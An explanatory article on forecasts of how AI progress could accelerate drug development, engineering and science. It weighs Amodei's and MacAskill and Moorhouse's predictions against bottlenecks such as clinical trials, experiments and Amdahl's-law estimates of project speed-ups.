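# Forecasting how AI progress spills over into medicine, industry and spaceflight

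## From AI capability to results in slower fields

Spillover is progress in one field caused by gains in another. Forecasts of spillover from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much faster medicine, manufacturing, spaceflight and other slow-moving fields will advance as AI becomes more capable. Economists, drug developers, engineers and professional forecasters have worked on the question, and their answers range from decades of medical progress within a few years to hardly any change of pace.

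In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof at once. An AI system may also propose a drug molecule in an afternoon, but a computer can't confirm that the drug works, so chemists still have to make it, and doctors still have to give it to people and wait to see who gets better. By the autumn of 2026 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which follows such drugs through human trials. The candidate nearest to approval, a psoriasis pill, had a decision due in early 2027.

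### Capability, adoption and outcome

Capability is what an AI system can do, adoption is how widely people use it, and outcome is what changes in the world as a result, such as fewer deaths from a disease. The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials shows how a forecast can be right about capability but wrong about outcome.

In January 2020 the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and the British company Exscientia announced a trial of DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The announcement, in University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020), credited Exscientia's AI platform and Sumitomo's knowledge of the relevant chemistry. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the partners had finished the exploratory research within 12 months, compared with a usual average of 4.5 years.

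Someone who predicted in 2015 that AI would soon cut the search for a drug molecule from years to months would have been right, at least for this project. Drug companies also took up the tools. Fortune (2025) cited a Boston Consulting Group count of at least 75 drugs and vaccines from AI-focused firms that had entered trials by January 2024. But it would have been wrong to predict that patients would get new medicines sooner as a result. Sumitomo disclosed in January 2022 that it had abandoned DSP-1181, which had not met the trial's criteria, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*. The drug had looked safe, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, cites the case as evidence that quick discovery does not guarantee progress in the clinic.

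One abandoned drug is weak evidence about the quality of AI-designed molecules, because most drugs that enter trials fail, whoever designed them. The more useful lesson is that AI had shortened a stage that comes before the ones in which most candidates fail.

Recursion Pharmaceuticals, a Utah company that uses AI and laboratory robots, forecast that it would have 100 drug candidates in human trials within its first ten years. Endpoints News counted four at about the ten-year mark. By 2025 the company's robots could run 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Fortune, but the company still had no approved medicine.

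Across the whole industry, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Over the same period, one technique for making large collections of compounds improved 800-fold and DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold. These figures come from OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a paper that presents AI as the remedy. Better tools may still have helped, since the decline might have been steeper without them. Jack Scannell, who named the trend "Eroom's law" (Moore's law backwards), told Fortune that the remaining diseases are those for which results from laboratory models are too often wrong.

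### From a drug target to an approved medicine

Drug development usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, then alter the best ones to make them stronger and safer. Researchers test these in cells and animals to find a dose and look for toxic effects. If the FDA agrees, human trials begin. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests whether it has a benefit in large groups, usually by comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then applies for approval.

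*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US health department, estimates average durations, trial sizes and pass rates for each stage. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives more recent pass rates, for 2014 to 2023, from the drug-industry database Citeline.

| Stage | Average length (months) | Average patients per trial | Share that pass, Sertkaya and Berger | Share that pass, Norstella |
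|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | – | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 27.8 | 51 | 60.2% | 47% |
| Phase II | 34.0 | 235 | 35.9% | 28% |
| Phase III | 38.0 | 630 | 65.5% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | – | 88.3% | 92% |

Multiplying the pass rates for each stage gives a drug's chance of reaching the market. It is 8.5% from the start of laboratory work and 12.5% from the start of Phase I on Sertkaya and Berger's figures. On Norstella's figures, the chance from Phase I is 6.7%, so between one in eight and one in fifteen drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Phase II has the lowest pass rate in both sets. The fall in pass rates is not all bad, because Norstella attributes part of it to companies abandoning weak drugs earlier, before the expensive trials.

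The lengths in the table add up to a little over 12 years, but the phases overlap. A company typically starts Phase II 16.6 months after it began Phase I, while some Phase I work is still under way. Sertkaya and Berger took their overlap ratios from earlier research, and applying them to all three phases gives a total of about 117 months, or just under ten years. Roughly seven of those years fall between the first human trial and approval.

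Recent measurements are longer. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them, put the median for clinical development alone at 10 years in 2025. Its research arm, the IQVIA Institute, found in *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) that trials had lengthened overall and that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months. AI was already in wide use by then. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported better early-trial results for AI-assisted drugs at small companies but no effect on the industry's overall speed.

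Faster design by itself could shorten the path by at most about a quarter, because laboratory and animal work takes 31.2 of the 117 months. Removing that work entirely is unrealistic because animal tests would still be needed. The saving looks larger if exploratory research alone takes 4.5 years, the baseline the DSP-1181 partners used, but that is longer than Sertkaya and Berger's average for everything before human trials. Better choice of drugs could matter more. If AI doubled the Phase II pass rate and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many approved medicines, though no single medicine would arrive sooner. It is often unclear whether forecasts of "faster medical progress" refer to shorter development or more approved medicines.

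### From a design to a working machine

Rocket development starts from a requirement, such as carrying a given payload to a given orbit. Engineers work out a design largely in simulation, then build the parts and test them separately, for example by firing an engine on a stand or pressurising a tank until it bursts. Next they assemble a complete vehicle and fly it. They revise the design after each test, often many times. Production then requires tooling, suppliers and trained staff, and the fiftieth vehicle has to perform like the one that passed the tests. Other complex machines, from aircraft to industrial robots, go through much the same steps.

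Rocket launches are licensed at a different stage than drugs. In the United States, a private company needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration before even a test launch, so the regulator can affect the pace of testing. An airliner gets its main approval after the test programme and before it carries passengers.

When a rocket breaks up, its sensors have also usually recorded enough for engineers to find the faulty part, change it and fly again, whereas a company whose drug fails in Phase II often drops it and keeps only part of what it learned. Engineers can simulate much of a rocket from known physics, but nobody can yet simulate a patient. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers released several "virtual cell" models in 2025 that predict how cells respond to drugs, but these predictions still need to be confirmed by laboratory experiments. AI might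 therefore speed up each round of hardware design more than it speeds up a trial, although each round still uses up a real vehicle.

### What slows a field down

Four kinds of constraint turn up along both paths, and a forecast depends heavily on which one is the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step.

Delays set by physical or biological processes are the hardest to shorten. Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a disease that scars the lungs, entered Phase III in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the trial is planned to include about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with one year of treatment and main results around October 2029. More intelligence cannot shorten the year of treatment, although researchers can sometimes measure an earlier sign of benefit instead. The other two years could be shortened, since they go at least partly to finding patients and handling data. Spaceflight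 has similar physical limits, since a spacecraft bound for Mars on an ordinary trajectory spends months in transit.

A shortage of useful data is harder to see from outside, because a field can have plenty of the wrong kind. Recursion had run over 300 million experiments by 2025, Fortune reported, but these mostly produced images of cells in miniature samples, which don't show what a drug does to a sick person over several years. Stanford HAI observed that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs so far have come in fields with strong existing data, such as structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

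A field can also run short of laboratories, test stands, factories, steel, and the money to pay for them. Trials also need patients and clinics to treat them. By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, a Phase III trial costs about $53,000 per patient, and companies run 2.66 such trials on average for each application, for a total of roughly $89 million per drug. Cheaper ideas from AI don't lower that cost, and they may lengthen the queue for testing, since AI can propose far more molecules than scientists can afford to test.

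Rules and institutions are the constraint that people can change by deciding to. According to OpenAI, the FDA's own review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after 1992. (Sertkaya and Berger's 16.2 months is higher in part because it includes the time companies take to answer the agency's questions.) But hospitals also have to sign contracts, ethics boards have to approve protocols, and companies have to raise money before the next trial. These steps can widen the gaps that the IQVIA Institute measured, which faster review would not close.

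### How forecasts work, and what they mean by AGI

Forecasters can get from these facts to a prediction in several ways. They can argue from premises about which steps intelligence can speed up, which requires a judgement about each step. A model puts the same reasoning into equations, using numbers such as the share of research tasks that AI can do and how easily plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A survey needs questions exact enough to settle later and people whose judgement deserves weight, such as superforecasters, who have a measured record of accuracy. Some surveys collect conditional forecasts, which assume that another event happens first. For example, forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform, predict the world's death rate from infectious disease five years after advanced AI arrives. An engineering estimate adds up masses, energy, costs and build times,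 so it needs at least an outline design. Extrapolation continues a past trend, so it needs a long record and some reason to expect the trend to hold. The choice of trend matters a great deal, because extending drug approvals per dollar and extending AI test scores would give nearly opposite pictures of medicine in 2035.

Many of these forecasts count from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Definitions differ in how much of that work they require and in whether they include physical tasks. Some require only that a system exist in a laboratory, others that it do the work as cheaply as a person or that businesses use it. In 2026 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030, with wide ranges around both. A prediction of some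 medical advance "within ten years of AGI" therefore shifts by about three years depending on which of these counts as AGI. Whether the definition includes physical tasks matters even more for the slower fields. A definition that includes robots able to do most manual work already assumes that part of the shortage of equipment and labour has been solved, so predicting fast progress after that kind of AGI is a much weaker claim than predicting it after AI that can only think and write.

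## The argument that abundant intelligence would compress decades of progress

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he ran the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of fast spillover into medicine. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He stands to gain if people believe him, but he gave his reasons in enough detail for others to check.

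The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, a term Amodei prefers to AGI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone on a task for days or weeks and do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and telling laboratory staff which experiments to run. It has no body, though it can operate laboratory robots. Millions of copies run at once, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Because this definition leaves out general-purpose robots, physical work in his forecast depends at first on existing people and machines.

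### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei asks, as economists do, how much one more unit of an input helps when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Science might likewise gain little from more intelligence, and he lists five things that could hold it back.

Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power would let scientists predict them only slightly further ahead. People add limits through laws, ethical rules and a reluctance to change their habits, and the laws of physics set the last limit.

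Amodei expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to loosen with time, because AI can work on the limits themselves. It might develop a cell test for a question that now requires live animals, design an instrument that collects the missing data, or find ways to run clinical trials with less bureaucracy. He therefore expects progress to start slowly and speed up. He thinks AI will probably come to improve itself, but that this will change the rest of science less than many people imagine, because experiments and institutions will still limit the pace.

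Amodei acknowledges that the key question is how quickly the limits loosen. For biology, his answer is an overall guess of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which leaves little room for slow steps. A new laboratory method that takes four years to develop and validate would use up most of a five-year window.

### How ten times the discoveries becomes a century

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

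He has several reasons for thinking talent is the scarce input. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck or long searches. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Successful projects have often been small and unfashionable, so money doesn't seem to have been decisive either. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue hundreds at once.

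Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds to get right. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. He sees no firm limit on how many projects can run at the same time, but thinks each one needs some minimum amount of time.

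The tenfold figure assumes that the rest of biology speeds up along with the major discoveries. If these discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its usual pace, ten times as many of them would make the field only 5.5 times faster. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years about 27. Amodei argues that everything else mostly follows from the discoveries. Medicines have been slow to follow. Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply almost ten years from the start of laboratory work to approval. Amodei expects very effective drugs to get through in about a year, but Teslo disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

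### The medical predictions

Amodei added a list of specific expectations to the forecast, which he said was not based on a rigorous method and would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

| Area | What he expects within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | What he expects to remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving germs, such as drug-resistant hospital strains |
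| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Some rare cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening, and cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, possibly by simple means | Reversing existing damage |
| Diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | – |
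| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions linked to brain structure, such as psychopathy |
| Lifespan | Doubling, to about 150 years | Confirming it within the period |

Several of these predictions extend a past trend. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and Amodei infers that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. But at 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% over a hundred years, and a 95% fall would take almost 150. Compressing a century of progress would therefore not be enough to reach his cancer figure unless the decline also sped up. The lifespan prediction has weaker support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing is a different problem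 but still relies on the trend, along with drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

He kept the same definition of powerful AI in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The next month, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 90% chance such AI would exist within ten years. His hunch was that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. Most of his remaining doubt about the technology concerned work that is hard to verify, such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. That doubt matters for his medical forecast, which depends on a tenfold increase in such discoveries.

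The essay had treated the spread of new medicines as a strength of the field, since people generally use them once they exist. Speaking with Patel in 2026, Amodei emphasized the delays. He said that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that half a century of polio vaccination has not eradicated polio. He also worried that AI would find drugs faster than regulators could process them.

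Amodei's public claims about medicine have become bolder. In September 2026 he repeated the 5-to-10-year forecast for most diseases (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express, *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that his 2024 timeline was conditional on powerful AI and set different goals for the four diseases. The dates are compatible if powerful AI arrives by about 2027. But the goals have grown, since in 2024 he expected only better treatment for heart disease and doubted that doctors could reverse existing Alzheimer's damage.

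### The technology explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse use a growth model from economics to reach a similar conclusion for technology as a whole. They define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their forecast starts at "parity", when AI systems together contribute about as much research thinking as all human researchers do. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, because each year models need about a tenth as much computing power to run and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. If anything like this continues after parity, total research effort would rise sharply and might cause a similar jump in technology, which they call a technology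 explosion.

The model relates technology to research effort as follows:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. The exponent β accounts for each further advance taking more effort as easy ideas run out. They set it at 2.4, using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015.

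The model gives a simple rule for steady growth. If technology grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant too. S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. These changes cancel out only if λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of technology. Dividing by β gives:

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

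With their values, λ/β is 0.75/2.4, or 0.3125, so research effort that grows at 4% a year supports technology growth of 1.25% a year, their baseline for the aggregate economy. Technology here means productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A century of growth at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

To fit that century into a decade, technology has to grow at 12.5% a year, which by the rule requires research effort to grow at 40% a year. But the rule applies only once growth is steady. To reach the faster rate at once, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ten years of growth at 40% then multiply it by another 29, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold. If effort instead grows smoothly from the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double every year, for a total increase of about 1,000-fold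 over the decade.

Even their conservative scenario goes far beyond this. It assumes that companies can no longer build bigger training runs, that AI does not speed up its own improvement, and that the remaining trends slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, which the model converts into more than 300 years of technological progress.

Critics have questioned the model's growth figures. The trends depend on one another, because companies would probably invest less in computing power if algorithms stopped improving. The comparison also somewhat favors AI, because it counts every gain in computing power for AI but ignores human researchers' better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total research effort would still grow much faster than before if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. That is true, but a hundredth of the current pace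 is about 24% a year, which by their own rule gives technology growth of 7.5%. This is six times the normal rate, short of the tenfold increase they need. If AI progress slowed only to fivefold growth a year, as in one of their scenarios, technology growth would easily exceed that threshold.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has become a little more cautious about when parity will arrive. An earlier version called it fairly likely "within the coming years", while the later web text has "within the coming decade or two".

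### Was biology short of talent?

Both forecasts assume that more thinking produces more discoveries. Amodei's evidence comes from successes, so it doesn't show how many equally able people spent their careers on tools that never worked. Repeated breakthroughs by the same people don't prove that ability was the cause, because an early success also brings money, equipment and good students.

Part of the 25-year CRISPR delay may also have been a wait for data and instruments, which more intelligence speeds up only indirectly. Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, replied to Amodei in November 2024 with *Levers for Biological Progress*. It notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, and that biologists have had tools for studying molecules such as DNA and proteins for only about 40 years. Cleverer biologists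 in the 1980s would still have had very few genomes to compare.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also have to show that AI can do the thinking. In 2025 they relied mostly on test scores, such as results on PhD-level science questions, and critics objected that answering set questions well doesn't show an ability to do research. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, which weakens that objection for problems whose answers a computer can check. An early sign in biology is Mion's report that Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new gene-editing mechanism, the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind. Finding a mechanism is an early step, though. Amodei himself notes that researchers have had to keep improving CRISPR's accuracy and its targeting of particular cell types to make it safe for patients.

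It may also be wrong to treat AI researchers as extra human ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human brains did not evolve to do science, whereas companies can train AI specifically for it. One system could master many fields, or spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication effect to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. AI copies would not get worse as their number rose, so λ might be closer to 1 for them, and progress might be faster than the model predicts.

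### Thinking in place of experiments

Amodei answers the common complaint that AI can analyse biological data but can't produce more or better data by saying that people should think of powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs the staff or robots that run them, and invents new methods. Current uses are more modest. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents that help these institutes analyse and annotate data and coordinate work. An Anthropic manager said the essay had inspired him, but these tasks support experiments rather than replace them.

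McCarty doubts that even a superintelligent virtual biologist could get far without better laboratory methods. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict, without trying it, whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal, apparently because related proteins compensated. A computer model of the cell could replace some of this work, but building one requires a great many measurements from real cells. McCarty disagrees with Amodei mainly about order, because he thinks AI would help solve these problems faster but that the experiments have to improve first.

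MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to such objections that a century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enough to make up the total even if medicine made no progress at all. This may support their headline forecast, but it gives no reason to expect better treatments for patients, and they themselves expect drug development to speed up less than computer science. They also acknowledge in a note that averaging does not work well for productivity, because a sector that improves quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did.

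They also reply that researchers could reuse old data and replace many physical experiments with simulations. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has produced more than 200 million predicted structures and in some ways saved millions of years of laboratory work. But AlphaFold succeeded in a field that already had strong experimental data. Its predictions also leave out details that matter for drugs and that laboratory methods can reveal, such as how other molecules attach to a protein.

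MacAskill and Moorhouse then add physical inputs to the model. They replace S with C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is equipment and physical labour. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If P does not grow at all, thinking has to jump about 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow 57% a year instead of 40%. Over ten years, that makes about 7,400-fold growth in thinking. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the ten million-fold growth in their conservative scenario.

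This calculation is reliable only if its formula is right, and the formula assumes that extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists' weak-link models instead limit what thinking alone can achieve. It is hard to tell from the historical record which is right, because laboratories and equipment expanded along with the number of researchers, and thinking has never grown a millionfold while everything else stayed the same.

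### Getting more from each experiment

Even if experiments stay scarce, researchers can choose them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Amodei similarly suggests in a footnote that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so the second could go straight to the key questions.

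However, much experimental time goes to problems that no one could have planned for. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch this, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film. McCarty adds that even common experiments often give different results when repeated, which slows automation. AI might well have diagnosed the gasket problem in less than six months, but it would still have needed a person or machine in the laboratory to inspect the equipment.

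The economist Phil Trammell raised a more general objection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse include in a note. Researchers would first do the work that can be done in parallel. As their number grew, more of the remaining work would be experiments that have to happen one after another, and extra thinking would help less. One way to model this is to let the growth rate of technology rise with the logarithm of research effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. If the model matches λ = 0.75 at today's level of effort, a ten-million-fold increase raises technology growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the normal rate.

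That rate would be enough for a century of progress in a decade if it lasted all ten years, but growth would reach it only at the end. Growth would average about seven times the normal rate, giving roughly 70 years of progress. The calculation also leaves out that easy ideas run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

MacAskill and Moorhouse still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. One reason is that scarce experiments would become extremely valuable, so companies would pay for more laboratories and move staff into them, and later robots would run the experiments. An industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more of themselves, would expand this physical capacity much further. They also allow for a lag of a few years before extra research effort produces new technology, but they think this would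 delay the decade of rapid progress, not prevent it.

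## Estimates of how much faster a research project could run

Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast the pace of whole fields. Other researchers have started from a single project, split it into steps, and worked out how long each step would still take once AI did part of the work. The arithmetic comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share, while the rest takes as long as before. His rule, Amdahl's law, is:

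overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the original time that the new tool speeds up, and N is how many times faster that share becomes. The overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p), however large N gets. If AI can speed up 90% of a project, the whole project must therefore become less than ten times faster. Making that 90% ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the project 9.2 times faster.

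*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to people who work with AI agents. In Liang's model, some share of the decisions in any task are new enough that the agent can't guess what the person wants, so the person has to make them. Better agents shrink that share, but a task twice as large still takes about twice as much human time. Liang considers this compatible with Amodei's forecast and thinks it explains why Amodei expects a century of biology to take 5 to 10 years instead of 5 to 10 months. Liang accepts that the model could fail for agents that learn while they work, and that people have much less to do where a machine can check the result, as with mathematical proofs. The model covers only thinking, so laboratory work and waiting for patients would add more time.

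### A three-year project, step by step

In August 2025, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna made the same kind of calculation for biomedicine in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided a research project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing the experiment, getting ethics approval, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. They classed running the experiment as physical and the other eight as cognitive.

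They then searched the literature up to March 2025 for measurements of how much AI or automation had sped up any of these tasks, and found 20 speed-up factors in 16 publications. The factors fell into two clusters. At the low end, a robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, or 1.7 times faster. At the high end, a program wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours human editors reported, or 75 to 300 times faster. A mobile chemistry robot ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times faster than a person who needs half a day for each.

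Hebenstreit and colleagues took a factor of 2 from the low cluster for both cognitive and physical work, as an estimate of what current AI could deliver once laboratories adopt it. From the high cluster they took 100 for cognitive work and 25 for physical work, to represent the most advanced future AI. They describe the larger figures as conservative because some reported factors are higher. But they treat the reported values as upper limits, since developers mostly publish their successes and several of the comparisons are with slow manual work.

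Their formula is Amdahl's law written in months:

total research time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + incompressible time

Incompressible time is the time a process takes no matter how much intelligence is applied to it, such as the weeks cells need to grow. The example project takes 36 months, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, 3 of which are incompressible. The table gives the project's length in months for each combination of speed-ups.

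| | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2x faster | Laboratory work 25x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at today's speed | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2x faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100x faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If the cognitive work and the compressible laboratory work both go twice as fast, they take 12 and 4.5 months, and with the 3 incompressible months the project takes 19.5. Advanced AI without laboratory automation cuts two years of cognitive work to about a week, but the laboratory work still takes a year, so the project takes 12.2 months, a roughly threefold speedup. With both advanced AI and laboratory automation, it takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. Even infinitely fast AI and robots could speed it up only twelvefold, because 3 of the original 36 months are incompressible.

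The powerful AI in Amodei's forecast has no body but can operate laboratory robots, so it would speed up a project like this one by a factor of between three (12.2 months) and ten (3.6 months), depending on how much of the laboratory work robots can do.

The split between cognitive and physical work also obscures time spent waiting. On average, ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days and moving a paper from preprint to journal takes 199, even though a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. If the 199 days stayed fixed, the project in the example would take about ten months, and the speedup would fall from tenfold to 3.6-fold. This limit is less strict than cell growth because other scientists can read the preprint in the meantime and journals could choose to shorten the wait.

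### The same sum for a new drug

Drug development has a much larger fixed part. Suppose a drug takes 13 years from the first research to approval, and clinical development takes 8.3 of them, a figure between the roughly seven years that Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply and IQVIA's median of ten. Suppose also that AI can't shorten clinical development at all, because companies have to recruit patients and follow them long enough to see an effect. If AI made the other 4.7 years of work go 25 times faster, that work would take about ten weeks. The whole process would then take about 8.5 years, which is 1.5 times faster. If AI only doubled the speed of that work, the whole process would be 1.2 times faster.

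By the same calculation, a tenfold speedup would require the whole path to take 1.3 years, leaving about 1.1 years for clinical development. That matches the year or so that Amodei allows for very effective drugs, but it is too short for any drug that needs years of patient follow-up.

These estimates cover how long a single drug takes to reach patients, not how many drugs are developed. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates and companies could afford to test them all, little of the increase in new medicines would come in the first decade after powerful AI arrived, but the full increase could come in the second.

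### What eight researchers made of the figures

Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to test the advanced-AI factors against a project that each had led or coordinated and published in a leading journal. These projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the worked example. Cognitive tasks took 73% of the time, a share similar to that in the worked example.

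Most of the eight thought the speedup factors were too high for the core scientific work. All seven who answered the question on experiment design called 100x an overestimate, as did seven of eight for forming hypotheses. Seven of eight also called 25x an overestimate for running experiments. More of them accepted the factors for paperwork. Four of seven found 100x plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for writing the paper, and three of eight for the publication process.

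The respondents also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. All eight saw the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as a limit, which two rated moderate, four major and two crucial. Few worried about the need for people to set strategic direction. Some described delays in their own projects that no tool would have removed, such as taking blood from 200 people or measuring an effect three months after a treatment.

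Eight people are too few to represent the field, and Hebenstreit and colleagues present the survey as exploratory. It also asked only whether 100x and 25x were right, so it doesn't show which factors the respondents would have chosen instead. Much lower factors would still make a large difference. If thinking became 10 times faster and laboratory work 5 times faster, the 36-month project would take 7.2 months, a fivefold gain. The three months that can't be shortened affect the result more than the choice between 10x and 100x does, and Hebenstreit and colleagues chose the three-month figure for a hypothetical project.

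### Why a fast task can sit inside a slow project

The review by Hebenstreit and colleagues includes figures from Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments remotely for paying scientists. The company says it produces publication-quality data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, but that its customers publish only about twice as fast, in one year instead of 1.96. Removing a single three-month experiment from a two-year project would speed it up by only about 15%, so the doubling must come from shortening several such experiments or from savings elsewhere.

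In October 2026, the company Molecule.one combined its own software with Google's Gemini 4 Argon to look for a new reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule, a useful step in making drugs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, the AI took three days to propose a reaction and later wrote a plan for 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Chemists corrected the plan, but the first run mostly failed because two of the starting materials were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. One experiment that happened to leave out the problem ingredient worked, so the team replaced the ingredient and got the product in 37 of 96 attempts. The project took about a month. If chemists would have needed a week to write the plan, the AI cut the project from about five weeks to four, or by a fifth.

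A month may well be quick for a new reaction, but the team had no parallel group of unaided chemists to compare with. This gap is common because, while a task can simply be timed, measuring how much faster a whole project runs requires a second project for comparison.

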